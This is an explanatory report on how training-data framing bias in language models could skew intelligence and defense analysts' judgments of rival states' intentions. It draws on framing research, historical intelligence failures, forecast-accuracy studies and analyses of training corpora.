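# Training-data framing bias in AI systems that advise foreign policy and defense analysts

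## What framing bias is and how analysts use language models

Framing bias is a systematic skew in judgment caused by how a matter is described rather than by the evidence about it. Intelligence, defense and foreign ministry analysts now use language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, to summarise reporting, draft judgments and interpret what rival states intend. The models may bring framing bias into these analysts' work advising governments on foreign policy and defense. They learn from text that presents some states as threats and others as defenders, and companies that work in particular national settings then train them further.

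Suppose a duty officer in a defense ministry has five facts about Country A. It has moved two brigades to within 40 kilometres of its border with Country B. The brigades brought bridging equipment and a field hospital. Country A held exercises in the same area in three of the last four autumns. Last week it cancelled a round of talks with Country B. It has not called up reservists. The officer could write: "After breaking off talks, Country A has massed two brigades within reach of the border, with the bridges and hospital that an attack would need." Or the officer could write: "Two brigades have arrived in Country A's usual autumn training area with their engineers and medics. Country A has called up no reservists." Both versions are accurate, but a reader would probably think about reinforcing the border after the first and go on to the next item after the second.

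Entman's *Framing* (1993) gave communication research its standard account of what the officer is doing. To frame something is to select some aspects of what one perceives and make them more "salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral evaluation or remedy. Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. In that frame, civil wars were problems caused by communist rebels, the rebels were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

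A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman observed that American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war likely later. The coverage rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so few people considered it.

Psychologists study a stricter version of the effect, in which no information is left out. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other was a gamble with the same expected result. Of this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same option was described to 155 other people as 400 deaths, only 22 percent chose it.

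Tversky and Kahneman's respondents all had the same information, but the duty officer's readers do not. One never hears of the earlier exercises, and the other never hears of the cancelled talks. If the first reader fears an attack, that may be a sensible response to a lopsided summary, and the bias is in the summary. But if a reader who has all five facts changes their answer when only the wording changes, the bias is in the reader's judgment. A language model can introduce either kind of bias, since analysts use it both to write summaries and to interpret them.

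The way information is worded can greatly change a model's answers. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent wordings of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict, 20 times each. The models chose a given option in 4.3 percent of answers under one wording and 68.8 percent under the other, though some model families shifted much more than others. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) used material closer to an analyst's daily reading. It varied the headlines of Chinese news stories while keeping the facts the same, and models from four families changed their judgments of how misleading and how severe the items were. Because a voting problem is very different from a border crisis, the size of the gap in the first study doesn't indicate how large any bias about a rival state would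 be.

### Faults that are not framing bias

Every sentence in the duty officer's two versions is accurate. Framing bias therefore differs from factual error, such as writing 4 kilometres where the image showed 40. It also differs from what machine learning researchers call hallucination, in which a model invents content, such as a third brigade or an intercept that does not exist. Hallucination is a serious problem too. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes a June 2024 article in which Chinese military and civilian researchers judged the models of that time unsuitable for direct use on open-source intelligence (intelligence from public material) because they hallucinated so much.

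Deliberate deception requires someone who wants the analyst to be wrong, but framing bias does not. In a deception, Country A might plant forged orders or use a model to produce them. Recorded Future found that Chinese researchers worried about fake technical documents and deepfakes from foreign competitors, and it warned that Chinese counterintelligence could use the same methods against Western analysts. A deceiver can also exploit framing bias by leaking only true facts that support one conclusion.

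Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user in order to please, is more closely related to framing bias. *FramingQA* (2026), a test of how questions shape answers, distinguishes the two by the source of the error. A sycophantic model gives way to an opinion, an emotional tone or pushback, while a model subject to a framing effect reasons from a false assumption inside the question. The question "Why is Country A preparing to attack?" contains no opinion for the model to agree with, but it assumes that Country A is preparing to attack.

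### Why intentions are harder to judge than capabilities

Analysts separate what a state can do from what it plans to do. A judgment about its plans is called an intention assessment, and it usually rests on weaker evidence. *AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin and published in a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) journal, describes the two kinds of collection. Satellites can photograph missile placements, but no American policymaker can sit in on another government's foreign policy deliberations, so the agency has to recruit people with access to those deliberations.

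Even a perfect source inside the government might not settle the matter. Country A's leaders may have sent the brigades to keep both options open, so there may be no decision yet to discover. Their choice may depend on what Country B does next, including what B does because of its own analysts' assessment. Nearly every visible sign also fits more than one plan, because an army rehearses an attack with the same equipment it would use in a real one. When the evidence is this ambiguous, the way it is described has more influence, and so do analysts' own expectations, whether or not they use a language model.

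### How companies train a model and how users question it

In pre-training, the first stage, engineers assemble a very large body of text, called the training corpus, and have the model predict it piece by piece. After "The troops moved towards the", the model gives a probability to every possible next piece, perhaps a high one to "border" and a tiny one to "piano". The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be many billions, to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this through the whole corpus.

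A model can learn to portray some states as aggressive without explicit instruction. If articles tend to say that Country A's manoeuvres "threaten" and Country B's "reassure", a model that predicts those articles well will reproduce the difference. This stage of training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor adviser because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

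Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. People write example answers for the model to imitate. Raters compare answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Other models now do part of the writing and rating. Developers increasingly look to this stage for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment of AI.

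The examples and ratings are training data too. If a rater prefers "Country A is probably preparing an attack" to "the evidence fits either reading", that choice may train the model to portray Country A as more hostile, to hedge less, or both. A bias from training data may therefore come from a newspaper archive or from a few thousand ratings by a company's contractors.

Users steer a language model with a prompt, the text it receives before it answers, and this normally leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged. The prompt usually includes standing instructions from whoever runs the service, which the user may never see. Many systems also use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages to answer from. This lets an agency use its own reporting with a model that was not trained on it. Retrieval is also another way for frames to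 reach the model, through the software's choice of passages and the wording of the passages themselves.

Giving a model access to more information does not reliably eliminate framing bias. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models faced risky choices worded in terms of either gains or losses, and could consult up to four of seven information cards before choosing. In most models, the gap between choices under the two wordings shrank when cards were available, but it rarely fell within the 10-point limit the researchers had set in advance, and in two models it was larger at the higher card limits.

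### Odds and log-odds

Because a model works with probabilities, researchers can measure a lean more finely than by counting its answers. Suppose that a model must choose between "attack" and "exercise" and gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The odds are the ratio of the two, here 3, or three to one. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

A log-odds of zero means no preference between the two answers. Reversing the probabilities would give −1.10, so equally strong preferences in opposite directions get numbers of equal size. Log-odds also make it easier to see changes that look small in percentages. Going from 50 to 75 percent triples the odds, and so does going from 90 to about 96 percent, so each change adds 1.10 to the log-odds.

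In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions pairs of scenarios about two countries, forced a choice, and reported the results as log-odds. For Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the log-odds of favouring China were −0.15 in the base model and +2.91 after post-training. On a single question, that would mean the probability of favouring China rose from about 46 percent to about 95 percent. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift in odds, but that figure is measured from even odds (e to the power 2.91 is about 18). Measured from the base model, the shift is about 21-fold.

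Odds also show why a prior lean does the most damage in intention assessments. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, has this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A plans an attack ÷ probability of the evidence if A plans an exercise)

If Country A would be as likely to bring bridging equipment to an exercise as to an attack, the last ratio is 1 and the equipment doesn't change the odds. Someone who began at four to one for an attack stays at four to one, but the finished judgment will look as though the satellite image supported it.

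A state's conduct can justify starting at four to one. A state that has invaded two neighbours in ten years warrants a higher starting figure than one that has invaded nobody. The figure reflects framing bias to the extent that it comes from how people habitually write about the state rather than from what the state has done. In practice, these two influences are hard to distinguish.

### Where analysts already use the models

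On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* dates the report to 2025, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement in the writing, but Defense One's account does not specify whether humans helped write it.

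Ellis's plans bear more directly on framing than that one report does. The CIA intends to have AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. They will flag trends, edit drafts, compare them with the agency's tradecraft standards and help draft key judgments, the short conclusions at the start of an assessment. Ellis said that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", Defense One reports. But a key judgment defines the problem and identifies who is causing it, the first two items on Entman's list, and an analyst who edits a draft starts from the choices already made in it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, reports that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said a risk-free approach to new technology does not exist and the CIA cannot wait for one.

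The Pentagon's deployment is far larger and mostly further from analysis. Its GenAI.mil portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added ChatGPT Mil, from OpenAI, and a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude is absent because the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The portal had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and most of the department's work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

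The new models are approved only for sensitive unclassified material, so the portal's user count is little evidence of who uses a model to draft classified threat assessments. However, the intended uses of ChatGPT Mil include planning and policy documents, where a bias could matter. All three models come from American companies, so a user who checks one against another doesn't get a view from outside the country.

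Recorded Future pieced together the Chinese military's use of the technology from journal articles, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' claims, with evidence that runs to early 2025. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work. It is probably also using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, judging by a contractor's claim to have supplied one for open-source intelligence, though Recorded Future cautions that such sellers have reason to exaggerate. Chinese developers have also worked with foreign models. The June 2024 researchers built their military intelligence model on Llama, from the American company Meta. A Chinese analyst may therefore be using a model that was first trained on text chosen by an American company.

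Recorded Future is concerned that models built to conform to Communist Party ideology, or trained on ideologically biased analysis, would make PLA intelligence less objective. Researchers at a police university in Beijing raised the opposite concern in 2024. They warned that ChatGPT, an American product with a largely English corpus, could carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work, and they listed "ideological neutrality" among the dangers. Both sides expect a model to reflect its makers' outlook, but they disagree about which outlook is the distortion. Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science were more hopeful, arguing in November 2023 that generative AI could offer analysts a wider range of scenarios and check their conclusions for bias.

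### From text to assessment

For a slant in the training text to affect a threat assessment, the model has to absorb it in pre-training, or acquire one in post-training, and keep it. The slant then has to appear in the model's answer to a real question, given the prompt and retrieved documents. The analyst has to accept that answer, and the slant has to remain in the assessment after review and reach the people who decide. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences what the audience thinks. Similarly, a slant at one step is a reason to examine the next, where it may shrink, grow or disappear.

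## How analysts misjudge adversaries without machines

Intelligence services misjudged rival states long before language models existed. Their record is the right standard for judging a model, since an agency that rejects a biased model will go back to analysts who have biases of their own. The direction of the analysts' errors also matters, because a model with the same bias may strengthen it, while one with the opposite bias might partly cancel it.

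### Common errors in reading intentions

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, traced many analytic mistakes to the rules of thumb that everyone uses to cope with more information than the mind can process. He compared the resulting biases to optical illusions, which still fool people who know about them.

Mirror imaging is the assumption that an adversary reasons as the analyst would in its place. Analysts usually make this assumption when they know too little about the adversary. For example, an analyst in Country B who doesn't know how Country A's leaders view a border war may ask what a sensible government would do with two brigades and no reservists, and conclude that it would not attack. But Country A's president may face an election in six weeks that a small military victory would win. In May 1998 American intelligence failed to foresee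 India's nuclear tests. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the review of that failure, found that analysts had expected India's new government to weigh the consequences much as Washington would.

Anchoring is the pull of a first estimate on later ones. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman that Heuer retells, a wheel of fortune gave people an arbitrary number before they estimated what share of United Nations members were African. They guessed about 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and about 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Analysts face a worse version of this problem because they often form their first interpretation when the evidence is poorest. Heuer also describes an experiment in which people tried to recognise a picture as it slowly came into focus. The blurrier the picture was at the start, the clearer it had to become before people could identify it, apparently because they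 first had to discard a wrong guess.

Once analysts hold a belief, they tend to fit new evidence to it. Some of this is legitimate, since a rival's record can justify starting with odds of four to one that it is planning an attack rather than an exercise. The error is letting the belief change how they read the evidence. Suppose Country A is half as likely to leave its reservists at home if it plans an attack as if it plans an exercise. By Bayes' rule, seeing the reservists at home should lower the odds to two to one. An analyst who decides that Country A must be hiding its mobilisation will treat the same fact as neutral, or even as a sign of cunning, and keep the odds at four to one or raise them.

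Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, found that both hawks and doves held on to their beliefs about an adversary despite contrary evidence. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defense secretary, kept believing in Soviet expansionism despite Mikhail Gorbachev's major concessions. Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, still saw the Soviets as merely opportunistic after they invaded Afghanistan. Yarhi-Milo's explanation draws partly on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that observers hold different theories about which actions reveal a state's character, so one observer may dismiss evidence that another finds decisive.

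People also tend to explain a rival's acts by its character and their own by circumstances. Psychologists call the tendency to over-attribute others' acts to character the fundamental attribution error. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) describes a classic experiment in which people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what the writers really thought. Readers who knew that the experimenters had assigned each writer a side still inferred that the pro-Castro essays came from Castro's sympathisers, almost as strongly as readers who thought the writers had chosen freely.

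When a disliked rival behaves well, the error reverses. Political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria told one interviewer that their adversaries' hostile acts came from character and their friendly ones from circumstances. If Country A withdraws its brigades, an analyst in Country B may attribute the withdrawal to snow, and by that reasoning nothing Country A does can count in its favour. Thinking harder does not reliably help. In another experiment that Kahneman and Renshon cite, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives of other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them. This also made people more confident in their mistaken judgments, which is a concern for analysts because their work consists largely of thinking about other people's motives.

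### Which signs leaders and intelligence services trust

Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to find out which signs people use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. The study covers American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Many theorists expect governments to rely on "costly signals", meaning actions a state would be unlikely to take unless it meant them, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or signing a binding arms treaty.

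Political leaders often judged adversaries by what they already believed and by vivid personal impressions, including an opponent's tone of voice and mood. Neville Chamberlain and other British decision-makers repeatedly referred to Hitler's private assurances, which Hitler could give whether or not he meant them. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev did a great deal to change Reagan's mind about Soviet intentions.

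Intelligence services devote most of their resources to tracking military forces, which a state cannot easily hide and which produce figures that look scientific. They have also used this expertise to judge intentions. Britain's Chiefs of Staff thought that Germany would risk war when its forces were ready, and in April 1938 they estimated that this would not be before January 1942. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, and Britain declared war two days later. The chiefs had measured readiness carefully, but they had applied their own standard for starting a war instead of Hitler's.

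Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in American estimates of the Soviet Union. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project what forces Moscow would build and then used the projected forces to infer its intentions. An archive of such estimates will give a language model the original assumption twice, first as an assumption and then as apparent evidence.

Yarhi-Milo's findings have limits. Britain's Foreign Office, not the Chiefs of Staff, was responsible for political intelligence, so the chiefs' papers are an incomplete guide to what British intelligence thought. All three cases involve Western democracies judging undemocratic rivals. She also did not try to establish whether the observers were right. In the two Cold War cases, she found that American leaders did not base their views of Soviet intentions on the formal intelligence estimates at all.

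### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, largely by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had seen most of the preparations but explained them away because it believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the Concept."

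Israeli analysts reasonably believed that Egypt would not attack until it had the weapons to win. Their belief rested partly on good secret reporting from Cairo about what the Egyptian leadership thought it needed. But in late 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight with the weapons he had. He planned to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and so force the great powers to restart diplomacy. Israeli analysts were still asking whether Egypt could win a war, because that is how they would have decided whether to fight.

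A false alarm then strengthened the theory. In the spring of 1973 Egypt appeared to be preparing an attack, and Israel's military chief took costly precautions. Military intelligence said war was unlikely, and no war came. When Egypt massed troops and bridging equipment along the canal in the autumn, the analysts accepted Egypt's explanation that this was an exercise. A young intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, argued in early October that the exercise was cover for an attack, but his superior did not forward the argument to more senior officers. Then Soviet advisers' families began to leave Egypt and Syria in a hurry, which an exercise could not easily explain. On 5 October military intelligence listed the warning signs in detail but still judged war unlikely. A senior Egyptian source warned Israel that night, leaving it only hours to mobilise.

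The analysts' problem was therefore how they interpreted the facts, not a lack of them. Nearly everything they saw could have meant either an attack or an exercise, like the brigades in Country A, and they relied on the theory to choose between the two. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed much of the failure on their persistent belief in the theory.

### The KGB's RYAN programme

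The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, made the opposite mistake. In 1979 it began running a computer program called RYAN, or VRYAN, to warn of an American nuclear attack. The name comes from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in 2015, describes how the program scored danger.

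A KGB computer program set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and calculated Soviet power on the same scale. About 200 employees entered data on some 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The program's experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and have a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the score was 45. The experts considered a score below 40 dangerously inferior, and at that level the KGB and the military would tell the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that they could not guarantee the country's security.

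KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Anyone who accepted this assumption could read the score as a measure of hostile intent, although the scale did not measure intent and a peaceful United States of equal strength would have received the same score. The board suspected that Soviet leaders found a seemingly scientific number especially persuasive because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

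In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. Headquarters ordered its stations abroad to look for evidence of this, including information on NATO war plans, Reagan's airborne command post, and movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. From February 1983 stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the political officers working on the task in London believed an attack was imminent, but the station sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow. Two officers complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and they thought the station's own reports might be partly to blame.

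Headquarters had asked for one kind of evidence, and the people who supplied it did not believe it. The board never learned the program's individual elements, so it is unclear how much these reports affected the score. It also found no evidence that the Soviet military had tied the program to any operational plan.

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Participants repeatedly referred to bomber flights as nuclear "strikes" by mistake, and according to the National Security Archive (2015), such features matched the signs that Soviet intelligence had told its officers to look for. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise did not respond to the alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which later reviewed the episode, thought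 that they were right but had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what such an alert might mean.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought American analysts had then misread the Soviets in turn. In two special national estimates, in May and August 1984, the analysts declared with great confidence that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and dismissed the leaders' statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board objected that the analysts knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions and had explained away facts that did not fit. It also warned of mirror imaging, since Americans knew they were not going to start a third world war and could easily assume that Soviet leaders knew it too.

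How frightened the Soviet leaders were is still in dispute. The board relied partly on information that arrived after 1984, and it conceded that an analyst at the time could reasonably have thought propaganda was the more likely explanation. Some documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that certain leaders were only "rattling their pots and pans" to stop new American missiles from reaching Europe. The board's strongest criticism holds either way. Even if genuine fear was the less likely explanation, ignoring it could have led to a nuclear war, and the analysts did not warn the president of this in their estimates.

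### Do these errors favour hawks?

Kahneman and Renshon argue that psychological biases make people more hawkish, meaning more inclined to suspicion and aggression in a conflict and slower to trust or compromise when there is a chance to end it. They reviewed the biases that psychologists had recently documented and found that almost all of them pushed in this direction. If a leader hears from one hawk and one dove, these biases will make the hawk's arguments more convincing than they deserve to be.

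The attribution error makes a rival's hostility look permanent. Overconfidence lets both sides expect to win the same war. People also overestimate how obvious their good intentions are to others. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state during the Korean War, thought China had no grounds to fear the United Nations forces advancing towards its border, but China sent almost 800,000 troops against them.

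Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, makes settlements harder to reach. In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 on average to sell it, while people choosing between a mug and cash valued the mug at $3.50. Similarly, a government that gives up a tenth of its missiles may feel that it lost more than it gained from an equal cut on the other side.

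Kahneman and Renshon present this as a hypothesis. They accept that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision, and the experiments did not involve international conflict. The KGB's behaviour fits their argument well, but other cases do not. Kahneman and Renshon themselves wish that more politicians in the 1930s had blamed Hitler's conduct on his character rather than on Germany's treatment after the First World War.

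Israel in 1973 is harder to reconcile with the idea of hawkish biases, because overconfidence, which is counted as one of them, helped make analysts complacent. Israeli officers were so sure Egypt would lose a war that they did not expect it to start one. The American estimates of 1984 fit the idea even less well. Analysts' suspicion of Soviet motives led them to underrate the danger, because they took what may have been real fear for a trick.

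The argument is therefore more convincing about leaders who must choose between fighting and settling than about analysts who must say how likely an attack is. An analyst with a dark view of a rival's character can still estimate the immediate risk as either high or low. Checking a language model only for hostility towards a country could miss cases where it combines a dark view of that country with a low estimate of the risk.

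### How often analysts get it right

Famous intelligence failures don't show how often analysts are right, because historians study them for what went badly wrong. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, explains that the reports came from the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which informs government leaders about the Middle East and Africa. Analysts had attached a numerical probability to each forecast. One edited example gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

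The Canadian analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of even odds 94 percent of the time. Based on the variance Mandel and Barnes report, someone who always bet on the more common outcome would have been right only about 60 percent of the time. The analysts' Brier score was 0.074, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not.

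The analysts were also too cautious. Events they gave a 75 percent chance happened more than 75 percent of the time. Mandel and Barnes improved the forecasts by changing 75 percent to 90 percent and 25 percent to 10 percent, and adjusting other probabilities similarly. This reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They derived the correction from the same forecasts, so it might help less with new ones.

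In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubted that the result showed general skill. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, the best group explained about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, against 76 percent for the Canadians. But many of Tetlock's questions concerned events five or more years away, while 96 percent of the Canadian questions resolved within a year. The Canadian analysts were almost perfect on more than half of their questions, which suggests that many were easy. A Brier score also penalises a missed war no more than an equally large false alarm. Israeli military intelligence would have had an excellent score for the first nine months of 1973 if it had forecast every week that Egypt would not attack.

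*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), a larger follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, found that forecasts in the authoritative key judgments were as good as the rest. Easy topics did not seem to explain the analysts' success. However, 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts used language too vague to score. Neither this study nor the 2014 one shows how well the analysts judged intentions. The 2014 study breaks down its results by the analyst's seniority and by the forecast's difficulty, importance and time frame, and it counts a forecast about a harvest or an election as much as one about an invasion.

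Most other services have no such figures. *Assessing estimative accuracy* (2014) reports that the American intelligence community had never systematically measured the accuracy of its estimates, and Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations still do not track theirs. An agency would have to measure its own analysts' accuracy before it could tell whether a language model judges Country A better or worse than they do.

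## What the training text says about rival states

Israeli and Soviet analysts had secret reporting, but a language model learns about rival states from whatever text its developer could collect, mostly public web pages. The main public source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has saved web pages since 2008. Its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages.

### What developers collect

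The companies behind the leading models do not publish their training corpora. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the industry as "systemically opaque" about training data. Outsiders therefore study open corpora and have to assume the commercial ones are similar.

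Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has one of the best-documented open corpora. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common Crawl supplied 76.1 percent and academic documents 13.6 percent. Most of the rest was computer code and mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied only 0.04 percent.

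These proportions differ from those of the web because the developers filtered the documents and changed the mix of topics. From 252.6 billion web documents, they removed spam, adult pages and everything their software did not identify as English, then deleted duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. They sorted these into 24 topics, including politics, using categories from *Organize the Web* (2025). They then raised the share of science and software because small trial models trained on such a mix did better on tests. A developer who only wants to improve a model's programming may therefore also change how much political writing it learns from.

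The share of news varies between corpora. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) reports that a classifier with 78 percent accuracy labeled as news 28 percent of the Common Crawl part of a Polish corpus and 18.7 percent of the whole corpus. In a small English research corpus described in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a news collection made up 8.8 percent and Wikipedia 6.0 percent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits of C4, an older English corpus, which found that it leaned heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news outlets such as the *New York Times*. None of these figures separates foreign affairs from other news.

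A public corpus contains no current classified reporting, apart from leaks. Governments release old files slowly and selectively, as the United States did with its review of the 1983 war scare. A corpus also lacks most of what a rival government discusses in private. Sadat kept his decision to fight in 1973 secret, so training a model on every Egyptian newspaper from the previous winter would probably have given it no more information about that decision than the Israelis had.

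Uneventful years also produce little text. If two armies face each other across a border for ten years without firing a shot, reporters don't write a story each day saying that nothing happened.

### Which languages dominate

English accounts for about 45 percent of the text in Common Crawl and Chinese for about 5 percent, according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. Olmo 3's developers discarded text in other languages, so nearly everything the model learned in pre-training about China or Russia came from English text. Some of that text comes from India, Pakistan or the English editions of Chinese newspapers, so it doesn't always reflect an American point of view.

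Even 5 percent overstates how much useful Chinese text there is. Zhang and colleagues examined tokens of at least three Chinese characters in a sample of the Chinese pages that Common Crawl saved in February 2026, and classed 79.5 percent of them as pollution, mostly pornography. Their method can't detect political bias. Developers can remove most of the pollution, and several cleaned Chinese corpora contain less than 1 percent. But a company's filters then determine much of the Chinese text that a model learns from.

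Developers also have a practical reason to limit text in some languages. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that multilingual text made up 4 percent of a trillion-parameter model's training corpus. The developers found that lower-quality text in Slavic languages, Arabic or Japanese could considerably reduce the model's scores on English and Chinese tests. A developer who cares about those scores may therefore leave out a lot of Russian and Arabic writing.

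The language of a question affects current models' answers about the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, which does not show a bias, since the evidence may favour Ukraine's side on many of these questions. The differences between languages are harder to justify, because the evidence about the war is the same in all of them.

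Chupilkin also found that scores leaned less towards Ukraine for countries whose people have a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57) and more towards Ukraine for countries that give it more aid relative to their economies. Local writing about the war could explain this, but Chupilkin did not trace any narrative through the training text. Some of the pattern may instead come from the model giving middling answers to statements it can barely process. The score closest to neutral was in Sango, which is spoken mainly in the Central African Republic and has very little text online.

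### How a lopsided archive becomes an answer

Suppose Country A has held 30 exercises near its border and three of them turned into attacks. Writers produced 360 sentences about each of those three, all describing the exercise as hostile, and ten sentences about each of the other 27, all describing it as routine. The archive then contains 1,080 sentences that describe an exercise as hostile and 270 that describe one as routine, so 80 percent of the sentences describe a hostile exercise although only 10 percent of the exercises led to an attack.

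Training makes a model match the first of these percentages. Pre-training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives probability p to the hostile reading, and 1 − p to the routine one, its average penalty over the archive is:

average penalty = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.64 when p is 0.95. It is lowest, at 0.50, when p is 0.8, because the slope of the formula is zero when 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p). A well-fitted model therefore gives the hostile reading a probability equal to its share of the sentences.

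The user normally sees one answer and not this probability. If the software always picks the likeliest reading, it will call the exercise hostile every time, so an 80 percent majority in the text becomes a unanimous verdict. More often, the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. A temperature below 1 makes likely answers even likelier. The adjustment raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring them:

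0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

The same model can therefore classify the exercise as hostile 80, 94 or 100 percent of the time, depending on a setting the analyst may not know about. The actual share of exercises that precede attacks is still 10 percent.

A real prompt is longer than the start of one sentence, and a well-fitted model's probabilities depend on all of it. If writers seldom call an exercise hostile when the army has not called up its reservists, including that detail in the prompt will lower the probability that the model calls the exercise hostile. If the training text also includes the true rate at which exercises precede attacks, the model might correctly answer "10 percent" when an analyst asks for it, but still describe the latest exercise as a threat when asked for a summary.

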